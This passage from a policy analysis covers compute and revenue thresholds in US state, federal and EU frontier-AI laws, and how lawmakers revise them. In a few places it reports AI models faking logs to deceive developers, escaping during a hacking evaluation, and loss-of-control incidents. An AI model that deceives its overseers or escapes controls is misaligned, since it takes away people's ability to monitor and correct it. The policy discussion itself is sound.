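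| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 | As in California | The fuller ones |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | All |

A cost floor is based on what a model cost to train, regardless of who made it, so even the richest company would be exempt if its training run cost less than the floor.

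A company's revenue is easy to check against published accounts, but it can be a poor guide to whether the company is building dangerous models. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the most powerful model in existence and stay below a revenue floor indefinitely. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover such a laboratory. California's floor also applies with a delay, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not need a safety framework under the state's rule until 2028.

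A gross revenue threshold can also catch the wrong companies. The Saudi oil company Aramco has trained a model that Epoch AI estimates used slightly more than 10^25 operations. If Aramco trained one above 10^26 and came under California law, its oil sales would put it in the same class as OpenAI. Anthropic would count only "AI-derived" revenue. That would exclude oil sales, but a software company that adds AI features to its existing products could still dispute how much of its revenue counts. Anthropic would also adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation, which California does not do. At 3 per cent inflation, the threshold would reach about $580 million after five years.

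### How the state laws changed

Wiener's SB 1047 originally had no cost floor. According to the forum post *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also smaller models that developers could expect to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. The second test was meant to account for better algorithms. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer in late 2026 needs only about 10^25 operations to match such a model, so the second test would by now apply from roughly the threshold that Anthropic wants Congress to adopt.

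By the time the bill reached Governor Newsom, legislators had dropped that test and defined covered models by compute and cost. Newsom vetoed it partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which he feared would give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model. A floor resolves neither objection, because the first would require wider coverage and the second would require rules that depend on how people use a model.

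SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and asked much less of developers above it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's first revenue floor was one of the committee's own amendments, made in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators narrowed the bill further in September:

| Subject | Earlier in 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
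| Revenue floor | $100 million | $500 million, with lighter duties below it |
| Models covered | All of a covered developer's foundation models, though it could exclude those without material catastrophic risk from its safety protocol | Only models above 10^26 |
| Who may redefine covered developers | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
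| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after a death or injury |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its September analysis, attributes these changes to "opposition concerns" but does not link any of them to a particular opponent. It lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, among the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further.

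Those last three groups opposed any company-size test. In a joint letter that the committee reprints, they argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. Another opponent may have asked for the higher floor, or Wiener may have offered it. The three groups also treated developers under $500 million as exempt from the bill, although those above the compute threshold still have the lighter duties.

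The groups quoted Bommasani and colleagues, who had advised California against generic company thresholds. Their advice was narrower than the letter's argument, since it covered only "customary" measures of company size that take no account of the AI industry. It would not rule out a threshold based on AI research spending. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, disagreed with the trade groups and praised the start-up exemptions for sparing firms it considered less likely to develop powerful models.

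The power that opponents took from the attorney general would also have applied mainly to large companies. From 2027 the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" every year, but could not have added poorly resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new law.

The change in which models count has had the largest effect so far. The July text required a company that had trained any model above 10^26 to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model. The enacted text requires reports only for models that are themselves above the threshold, so the 2026 Claude models that McCandlish puts below 10^26 need none. The July text also required developers to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, whether or not this materially increased catastrophic risk. Under that wording, the faked logs in the Hugging Face break-in would probably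 have required a report, provided OpenAI had already trained a model above 10^26.

The Center for Data Innovation reports that New York's March 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act replaced its $100 million cost floor and its clause on distilled models with California's language. A developer that trains a 10^26-operation model for less than $100 million now has at least the lighter duties, but a small model distilled from a frontier model falls outside the law. According to the public record, Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders made the changes to match California. Nothing in that record connects either deletion to a particular company.

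### The proposal for a federal threshold of 10^25

CSIS describes the core elements of these state laws as an inspiration for a possible federal bill. Anthropic's June framework uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its 15-day reporting deadline, but lowers the compute threshold tenfold. It also adds heavier duties for covered developers, who would have to publish risk reports every six months, use independent evaluators, and protect their whole development environment against theft.

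Heim and Koessler suggest, as a rule of thumb, that stricter duties should come with a higher threshold. Anthropic has combined stricter duties with a lower threshold and relies on the floor to keep small companies out. It says the thresholds reflect its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". It adds that the compute needed for such models may fall further, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. The framework gives no compute totals to support 10^25. McCandlish gave some evidence on 4 December, when he said that several frontier models had needed less than 10^26.

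His statement is a good argument against a threshold of 10^26 operations but a weaker one for 10^25. If most of the Claude models that matter took between 6 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 operations to train, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover them and exempt many less important models, but it would miss any that took 2 × 10^25. Anthropic knows the totals but has not published them.

#### The leaked draft

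On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework. If the draft also keeps the framework's definition of a covered developer, a company would have to pass both the compute threshold and the floor before any duty applied:

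- A start-up with a 3 × 10^25 model, $40 million of AI revenue and $100 million of research spending would be exempt.
- A laboratory with the same model, no revenue and $1.5 billion of research spending would be covered.
- A business with $2 billion of AI revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^24 operations would be exempt.

That "if" calls for caution because the draft departs from the framework elsewhere. The framework would have an agency review the criteria for covered developers every year and perhaps write rules to keep its guidance current. According to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also distanced himself from the text. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned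 AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said on 7 December that his staff had written it after requests from congressional offices and had gone further than intended. He also said that he had not read it.

The draft also gives California's harm figures a different purpose. SB 53 uses more than 50 victims or $1 billion of damage to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on that scale. Officials could not block a model that they expected to help someone kill 40 people. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that did not have to defer to its judgement.

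Safety advocates criticized the draft for giving the government so little power over covered companies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, though better on security and on automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded that the clause overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected instead to how many companies the draft would cover.

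### Sacks's argument

Sacks posted his first criticism on X on 17 October, under the title "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" In the opening that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei published a letter calling again for federal legislation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Taken together, Sacks's remarks make an argument with four steps:

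1. A threshold of 10^25 is far below the frontier.
2. Start-ups with less capable models will therefore come under the rules.
3. The cost of complying weighs more heavily on smaller companies.
4. The rules will therefore help rich laboratories against their challengers.

#### How far below the frontier

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, 100 times the proposed threshold. That is plausible for the largest training runs, since Grok-3 had already reached almost half that figure in early 2025. But McCandlish stated that some frontier models are less than a factor of ten above the threshold, so not all frontier models are near 10^27.

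A hundredfold gap in compute also closes with time. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match today's 10^27 model with 10^25 operations in a little over four years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it takes two. Sacks's comparison therefore shows only that a 10^25 model is behind the leaders now. To argue that such a model is safe enough to leave unregulated, he would need evidence about what it can do. Anthropic, likewise, has not shown that models begin to be dangerous at 10^25.

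#### Whether start-ups would be covered

Sacks is right that start-ups can reach 10^25 floating-point operations. Clark's method, updated for cheaper chips, gives a cost of about $4 million for such a training run in late 2026, which many young companies can raise. A compute threshold with no minimum company size, such as Europe's, would cover them.

Under Anthropic's framework, however, a company must pass a financial floor as well as the compute threshold. It could carry out more than 200 runs above the compute threshold in a year before it had spent $1 billion on research. Sacks's second step therefore holds only if the draft left out the floor or if companies grow past it. By "eventually", he may mean that they will grow. A start-up with $20 million of AI revenue that doubles every year would reach $640 million after five years, while inflation would have raised the revenue floor to only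 about $580 million. But by then the company would be large enough to afford an evaluator.

Sacks could make a stronger argument than the one he makes here by pointing to the rules for counting compute. Many successful AI businesses fine-tune others' open models. The framework covers companies that "develop AI models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP" but does not specify whether a modified model's total includes the compute used to train its base model. If it does, a company with $600 million of AI revenue could be covered after a small amount of fine-tuning, even if it had never trained a large model. A clause like Europe's one-third test would prevent most such cases.

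#### The cost of complying

Some compliance costs are the same for every company. Suppose evaluations, reports and security together cost at least $5 million a year. That minimum would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01 per cent for one with $50 billion. EconoTimes connects this to Sacks's earlier argument that small, focused models put pressure on the leading companies through lower prices and faster responses, a pressure that would be harder to apply with a fixed cost.

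A floor spares the smallest companies this cost, but the burden then falls on those just above it. Congress could reduce that burden by phasing duties in, as California does by requiring less of developers under $500 million. Anthropic's proposal has no lighter tier, so a company would go from no duties to all of them at once. Pooled public or industry funding for evaluators, which the framework suggests to protect their independence, could also lower costs for smaller covered companies.

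#### Who would gain

The last step depends on the two before it. If the floor is in the bill, small challengers pay the least, and the most exposed companies are mid-sized developers that compete with Anthropic but have much less revenue. This gives the largest laboratories an advantage, though a smaller one than Sacks describes. Lowering the threshold would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law, including most of those it released in 2026.

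Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its evidence, but it does not make a threshold of 10^25 operations too low. Sacks wants the rules to apply only to "true frontier companies", and the obvious way to select for companies is a floor on research spending. A higher floor would answer most of his objection without exempting the efficient frontier models that worry Anthropic. The two sides may therefore disagree less about who should be covered than their arguments over the operations threshold suggest.

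### Companies hold the evidence

Neither the public nor Congress can check most of the claims in this dispute, because developers rarely publish their compute totals. The best evidence for lowering the threshold, McCandlish's statement, came six months after Anthropic proposed the change and covered only one company. OpenAI, Google and xAI may have had equally good or contrary records in 2026, but legislators have no official figures to check.

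A company can also ask for a law without supplying the numbers it needs to work. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's federal blueprint, found that the blueprint specified the override of state law in far more detail than its measurement methods or threshold definitions. Policymakers would have to work out most of those methods and definitions themselves.

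The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities, in consultation with the private sector. Consultation alone would let companies share only the figures that suit them. Europe partly addresses this by requiring providers to give the Commission a compute estimate when they notify it of a model above 10^25. Congress could require confidential reports from every developer above a lower figure, such as 10^24, without imposing any other duty. Officials could then see how many models each possible threshold would cover, and who developed them, before choosing one. The reports would also have to include test results, because compute totals alone cannot show the level at which models become dangerous.

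### Staying just below a threshold

Any threshold that brings costs gives companies a reason to stay below it. Economists have studied this closely in France, where many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In the years they studied, firms that reached that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other things.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that French firms between 1995 and 2007 clustered just below 50 employees, with too few just above. By comparing actual firm sizes with those their model predicted without the rules that apply from 50 employees, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. In their main estimate, society lost 3.4 per cent of GDP because productive firms stayed too small and wages did not fall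 enough to keep everyone in work. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3 per cent.

The French result doesn't transfer directly to a $500 million revenue floor. Suppose full compliance costs $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales. Holding revenue at $500 million makes sense only if it would otherwise be below $525 million, because above that the company loses more profit than it saves on compliance. A company whose revenue triples every year grows through that range in about 16 days. A slow-growing firm might stay there longer, but few AI developers of this size are likely to grow slowly. California also counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting in two.

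Developers can hold down training compute much more easily than revenue. A developer chooses its training budget in advance, and stopping at 9.5 × 10^25 instead of 10^26 means using 5 per cent less compute. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, they make up for that reduction in 17 days. The developer could also shift work to activities that do not count towards the threshold, such as longer reasoning when the model answers. A compute threshold is therefore likely to produce more clustering just below the line than a revenue floor, but with less harm to the economy, because the developer gives up little.

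Clustering would mainly harm the rule itself, which would fail to cover models practically identical to those it does cover. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the American threshold, which could be taken as a sign of clustering. But McCandlish credits better algorithms, and he says some models used much less than 10^26, which a company trying only to stay under the threshold would have no reason to do. With published totals, researchers could look for a cluster just below 10^26, as the economists did below 50 employees.

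### Regulating companies instead of models

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes avoiding much of the argument over individual models by regulating mainly companies. A company's duties would start when its yearly spending on AI research or on compute passed a set amount. Much of the substantive regulation would then apply to the company's procedures and activities, which officials would examine. Rules for particular models and uses would remain, but with less weight.

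A trigger based on a company's total AI spending works better as models become more efficient. A company that spends $5 billion a year on AI research would be covered whether its best model took 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train. It could not escape by stopping a training run early or moving compute from training to inference, because both kinds of spending could count toward the total. Officials could also ask about unreleased models and how the company secures its systems, without first deciding whether each model qualifies. One of the thresholds in Michigan's pending bill is similar, as it is based on a developer's yearly compute spending on all its models.

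Spending is an even less direct measure of danger than the number of operations. The trade groups' example of DeepSeek applies fully here, because a small company that produces a dangerous model through distillation or cheap training would fall outside the law entirely. A law based on spending also has to specify which spending counts. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball defines "frontier AI research and development" partly by what an activity is intended to do, and companies with large research budgets could dispute that intention much as they now dispute compute totals.

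Under Anthropic's framework, once a developer is covered, its six-monthly risk report must include every model it offers to outsiders, with no separate compute test for each. If Congress kept that provision and the $1 billion spending test but removed the compute threshold, the leading laboratories would probably all still be covered. The threshold's main effect would therefore be to exclude businesses that earn or spend a great deal on AI without training large models. A small developer with a dangerous model would still not be covered unless officials could designate a model individually, as the European Commission can.

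## Who can change an AI threshold, and how

An AI threshold set in law applies until a body with the authority to change it does so. That body may be a legislature, an agency or the European Commission. Some rules also let officials correct the result for a single model without changing the threshold, and others contain a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically.

| Method | AI example | Who decides |
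|---|---|---|
| New statute | California's AB 1 would replace 10^26 with 10^25 | Legislature and governor |
| Agency rule | SB 1047 would have had a state agency set the compute threshold | Agency, within limits in the statute |
| Delegated act | The Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 figure | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Designation | The Commission can add a model below 10^25 to the systemic-risk class | Commission, one model at a time |
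| Rebuttal | A company can argue that its model above 10^25 does not belong in the class | Commission, at the company's request |
| Indexing | SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts with inflation | Nobody, once the formula is law |
| Relative threshold | The EU defines "high impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models | Whoever measures the leading models |

### Europe's powers

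Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act when it no longer reflects the state of the art. A delegated act changes specified parts of a law without a new law. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts a text and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Either can block the act or take away the Commission's power to adopt such acts, but neither can rewrite the text.

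The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change a threshold, but better algorithms favour a lower number and more efficient hardware a higher one. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act. It is less clear whether the Commission could stop using compute altogether, because the article lets it amend thresholds and supplement indicators but does not mention replacing the measure.

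The Commission has not yet changed the threshold, which was still 10^25 in December 2026, 28 months after the Act came into force. If Epoch AI's trend held, the largest training run grew about 40-fold in that time. Parliament and the Council also left the threshold alone when they amended the Act in July 2026. A study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, recommended raising it to 10^26, but that recommendation is not Commission policy.

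Designation lets the Commission add a model that the number misses. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
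- results on tests of ability, including how autonomously the model works;
- reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

The last two criteria, under which the Commission could designate a model partly because so many people and firms depend on it, have no counterpart in the American state laws. A company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons.

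Article 52 also lets a company rebut the classification of its own model. When it notifies the Commission that the model has passed 10^25, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the class. The word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers expected few such cases, but the forecasts suggest that dozens of models above 10^25 are no longer near the frontier. If their makers all filed rebuttals, Commission staff would have to review dozens of separate files, although one delegated act could remove all those models from the class at once.

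There is no widely known case of the Commission designating a model below the threshold or accepting a rebuttal. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so a designation should eventually become public. An accepted rebuttal may stay unknown, since the model would not appear on the list.

Using one power can also affect another. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it could still designate important models below it, but it would first have to find them, and their developers would no longer have to send it a compute estimate.

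### California's yearly recommendation

SB 53 gives no official the power to change its compute threshold. Legislators dropped a proposal to let the attorney general redefine what counts as a large developer. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions. A California Legislature analysis describes this as guidance on "redefining the scope of this bill" in light of technological developments. Legislators can ignore the advice, and changing the definitions would require a new law.

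SB 1047 would have gone much further. Under the version of the bill in AGORA, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation, including the one for fine-tuned models. If the agency had adopted nothing by 1 January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force until it did. That is a sensible default, because developers would still have had a rule to follow if the agency was slow. If Newsom had signed the bill, the agency would have been finishing its first compute figure in late 2026. Instead, it spent part of that autumn writing recommendations for new legislation.

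### The order and the report

Newsom asked for those recommendations on 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the agency until 16 November to assess whether changes to the state's AI safety laws would be feasible and effective. It listed four subjects as a minimum:

- independent evaluators stationed inside large developers;
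- independent checks on the documents that developers must file;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report.

The fourth subject is a threshold, but the compute line is not on the list. The order allowed other subjects, so the agency could still consider it. The incident definition took priority because a well-publicised attack had exposed its gap, whereas a model that falls below a compute threshold produces no event for anyone to notice.

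The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it. The Governor of California's summary recommends that the state set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would remove the compute threshold for those standards, because a company's duties would no longer depend on the size of its models. The summary also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement. It contains no compute figure and does not propose moving the 10^26 line.

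Legislators introduced bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session and 80 days after the governor's order. This first attempt to revise SB 53's threshold followed public alarm and that order. The review that SB 53 had set up played no visible part, because the Department of Technology's first yearly recommendation was not due until 2027. The drawback of a review triggered by alarm is that officials will mostly study whatever has just gone wrong.

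### AB 1 and the move to 10^25

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would lower the threshold for a frontier model tenfold. Mowshowitz counts this among the bill's main changes, alongside tougher enforcement. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), her official outline of the bill, does not mention the new threshold or give a reason for it. Anthropic had proposed the same threshold for federal law in June. McCandlish's statement about the Claude models supports a lower threshold, but he made it three days before the bill appeared, probably too late to influence the drafting.

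AB 1 would also change how the state decides which developers count as large. Bauer-Kahan describes them as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue of more than $500 million. The change would add some companies to the top tier and remove others:

- A laboratory with no revenue, $150 million a year of frontier research and a model at 3 × 10^25 has no duties under SB 53. Under AB 1 it would have the heaviest ones.
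- A company with $2 billion of revenue, $60 million of frontier research and a model at 2 × 10^26 has the fuller duties now. Under AB 1 it would keep only those that apply to every frontier developer.

AB 1's new spending threshold of $100 million a year on research is a tenth of the $1 billion in Anthropic's federal proposal. David Sacks complained that a threshold of 10^25 would cover start-ups, and that complaint is therefore stronger against AB 1 than against the bill he was attacking. A well-funded young company can spend $100 million a year on research long before it has a compliance department, and AB 1's heaviest duties include accepting evaluators assigned by the state.

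Developers would also have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of an incident would expand to cover the loss-of-control cases of summer 2026. A statute can change all these numbers together, which matters because they interact. For example, a lower compute threshold makes more developers subject to the faster deadlines. An agency with power over only one definition could not adjust the rest.

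The bill's prospects look fairly good. According to Mowshowitz, the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz supports the bill and expects it to pass in similar form once its technical problems are fixed. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Newsom will be leaving office by then, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign or veto the bill.

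California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house votes to make them urgent. If AB 1 passes in 2027 on the normal schedule, its threshold would apply from January 2028, almost 13 months after Bauer-Kahan introduced it. By then, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2026 using about 3 × 10^24 operations if methods improve threefold a year, or less than 10^24 if they improve tenfold. At either rate, models below the threshold could already have the ability it represented when the bill was drafted.

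### SB 27 and quarterly limits

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. It would impose limits, whereas the compute figures in AB 1 and SB 53 trigger requirements. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the largest developers could use only a certain share of their computing power for recursive self-improvement, and would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

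That would be by far the fastest schedule for revising a number in any of these laws. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before setting a limit. Doing this four times a year may be hard. California's ordinary procedure for regulations gives the public at least 45 days to comment and the state's Office of Administrative Law 30 working days to review them. Those two steps alone take about 87 days of a 91-day quarter, leaving about four days to read the comments. Regular quarterly changes would need a shorter procedure, which would give companies and the public less chance to object.

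A limit set as a share also allows more computing as the developer's total grows, unlike a fixed limit on the amount. Suppose a developer uses 10^27 operations a month and may devote 20 per cent of them, or 2 × 10^26, to self-improvement. If its computing grows fivefold in a year, the same 20 per cent allows 10^27 a month. To hold the amount steady, the office would have to cut the share by about a third every quarter, reaching 4 per cent by the end of the year. The power to adjust the share is therefore essential to the bill if legislators want to slow this research, but much less important if they only want safety work to keep its share of computing.

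Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 too, though he writes that he would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He also reports that an OpenAI employee known online as Roon likes other parts of the bill but worries about using fractions of compute as a measure. The worry is reasonable, because a company might reclassify research on self-improvement as something else. SB 27 partly addresses this by requiring monthly reports on how developers divide their compute, which independent evaluators would check. The reports would also give the emergency office current data for its decisions, which no official has for the 10^26 line.

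Both bills were still proposals in December 2026, and the legislature had not yet considered either.

### Letting a formula move the number

Indexing revises a threshold by formula, so no one decides each change. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation each year, rounded to the nearest $100. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures that regulators and companies both accept, so companies could have worked out the new amounts themselves.

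Compute has no equivalent of an inflation index. A legislature that wanted a threshold to follow a fixed level of ability would have to lower it as methods improved, and estimates of that improvement vary widely. After two years, a formula that assumed a tenfold yearly gain would set the threshold about 11 times lower than one that assumed a threefold gain. A legislature could write either formula into law, but nobody could defend the choice with much confidence, and it would matter far more than the 3 per cent or so that people argue about in an inflation index.

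A relative threshold moves with the leading models. The EU's definition of "high impact capabilities" is already relative, though it gives no number. A law could set a numeric version by covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, as Kumar and Manning tested in their forecasts. If the largest run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and a developer with a model at 1.5 × 10^26 would be above it. If a rival then finished a run of 3 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26 and the first developer's duties would end, even though its model was as dangerous as before.

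That developer would also need to know the size of its rival's training run, which companies usually keep secret. An official could solve this by collecting the totals in confidence and publishing one figure each quarter. The Commission already receives compute estimates from the makers of models above 10^25 FLOP, so it could do this more easily than any American agency.

SB 27 may contain another kind of relative rule. Focal News reports that Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not specify which ones. If the final text selects companies by rank, the number regulated would stay the same however large the industry grew. The sixth-fastest laboratory would be exempt even if its models were nearly as capable, so it would have a reason to stay sixth. That incentive is less of a defect in a bill meant to slow the AI race than it would be elsewhere.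 But a company could not tell whether the law applied to it until someone had measured how fast its competitors were moving.

### Definitions based on capability

Some proposals would stop using compute as the main test and have officials define which abilities matter. The Center for Data Innovation would give this task to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If that centre also kept the definition current, Congress would not have to legislate each time a test went out of date. Supporters can point out that the 10^25 compute threshold covers some models it shouldn't. A definition based on the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws would exclude a mediocre model, however much compute its developer had used.

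*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, each with its own safeguards, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The agencies would have six months to publish levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. In California, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed measure under which a new state commission would define a capability threshold for the companies it regulates.

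The main objection is that nobody can apply such a definition before testing the model, so duties that depend on it start too late to cover some of the danger. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation of their hacking ability, so a duty that began when the company finished the evaluation would have come too late. The plan is also circular, because a company would have to test a model to learn whether the law required it to test.

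Testing can also leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its Critical level for Astra, and confirmed the designation 25 days later. If a statute had used the same definition, a court might have had to decide which duties applied in the meantime. A legislature could settle this in advance by treating a model as covered until its developer shows that it is not.

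Supporters of capability definitions can answer much of the objection by using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Any model above 10^25 FLOP might have to be trained securely and tested, and whether it faced heavier duties would depend on the test results.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing before release for "frontier-defining models", because their abilities may be new and their risks poorly understood. The term implies a comparison with existing models, so a regulator would need a way to measure capability and current knowledge of what the leading models can do. This is workable for a duty that begins just before release, because the finished model exists and its developer has already tested it. The same comparison would be much harder to use for security requirements during training.

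### What faster revision costs

| Method | Speed | Legal certainty | Lobbying | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | About a year in California, if the bill passes | High | Heavy, but much of it on the record | Direct |
| Agency rule | Months | High between revisions | Recurs with each revision | Through the statute and oversight |
| Delegated act | At least three months after adoption, unless both institutions waive objections early | High between revisions | During drafting and the objection period | Parliament or the Council can block |
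| Designation or rebuttal | Depends on the file | Low for models in doubt | One company at a time, mostly in private | Weak; mainly through the courts |
| Indexing | Automatic | High if the index is public | Mostly when legislators choose the formula | Direct at the start, then little |
| Relative threshold | Automatic | Low unless an official publishes the figure | Over how to measure the leaders | Direct at the start, then little |

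Statutes have the best claim to democratic control, but companies can still influence them. Opponents of SB 53 won several concessions, but they did so in public proceedings, and outsiders can still compare the versions of the bill. If an agency revises a threshold every quarter, companies get four chances a year to press for a looser one. The affected companies would send specialists each time, while most other people would not notice. Developers also hold much of the evidence the agency needs. SB 27's verified monthly reports would reduce that advantage, which makes them nearly as important as the power to adjust the limits.

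Companies also have an interest in stable thresholds. A developer may spend months preparing a training run, and if officials lower the threshold in the meantime, it could face duties it had no chance to plan for. Officials can reduce this problem by announcing changes in advance or by applying a new threshold only to runs that begin after a certain date, but either step gives up some of the speed that justified giving them the power to change it.

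A legislature can set a threshold itself and still let an agency adjust it. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, uses a threshold of 10^26 "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation", which leaves the size of the adjustment to the commission unless another clause restricts it. A narrower version could let an agency move the figure between 10^24 and 10^26 if it publishes its reasons, and leave any change outside that range to the legislature. Replacing the metric itself, an option that Bommasani and colleagues wanted to keep open, is a bigger decision than adjusting the number, so there is a stronger case for leaving it to elected representatives.

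## What export controls on computers show about updating

The American government has already tried to keep a threshold for computing power up to date. From the early 1990s to 2006, a company needed a licence to sell a computer to countries such as China, Russia and India if the machine exceeded a set number of millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Officials calculated this speed from a machine's design, whereas AI laws set thresholds for total computation. Officials raised the MTOPS threshold seven times in about eight years, nearly a thousandfold in all, and abandoned the measure four years later.

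### From 195 to 190,000

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), traces the series back to 1992. The table gives the levels for the countries that most worried American officials, excluding those, such as Iran and North Korea, where sales were almost impossible.

| Date | Level above which a sale needed a licence (MTOPS) | Who decided | Stated reason or evidence |
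|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Commerce Department | Its definition of a high-performance computer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | President Clinton | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Clinton | A Stanford University study of which machines were widely available |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Clinton | Machines with four and eight Pentium processors, expected a year later |
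| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Clinton | Manufacturers' forecasts of their next chips |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Clinton | A forecast machine of 26,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clinton | He said there was no meaningful standard and favoured ending the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | President George W. Bush | Manufacturers' forecasts of servers with 32 processors |

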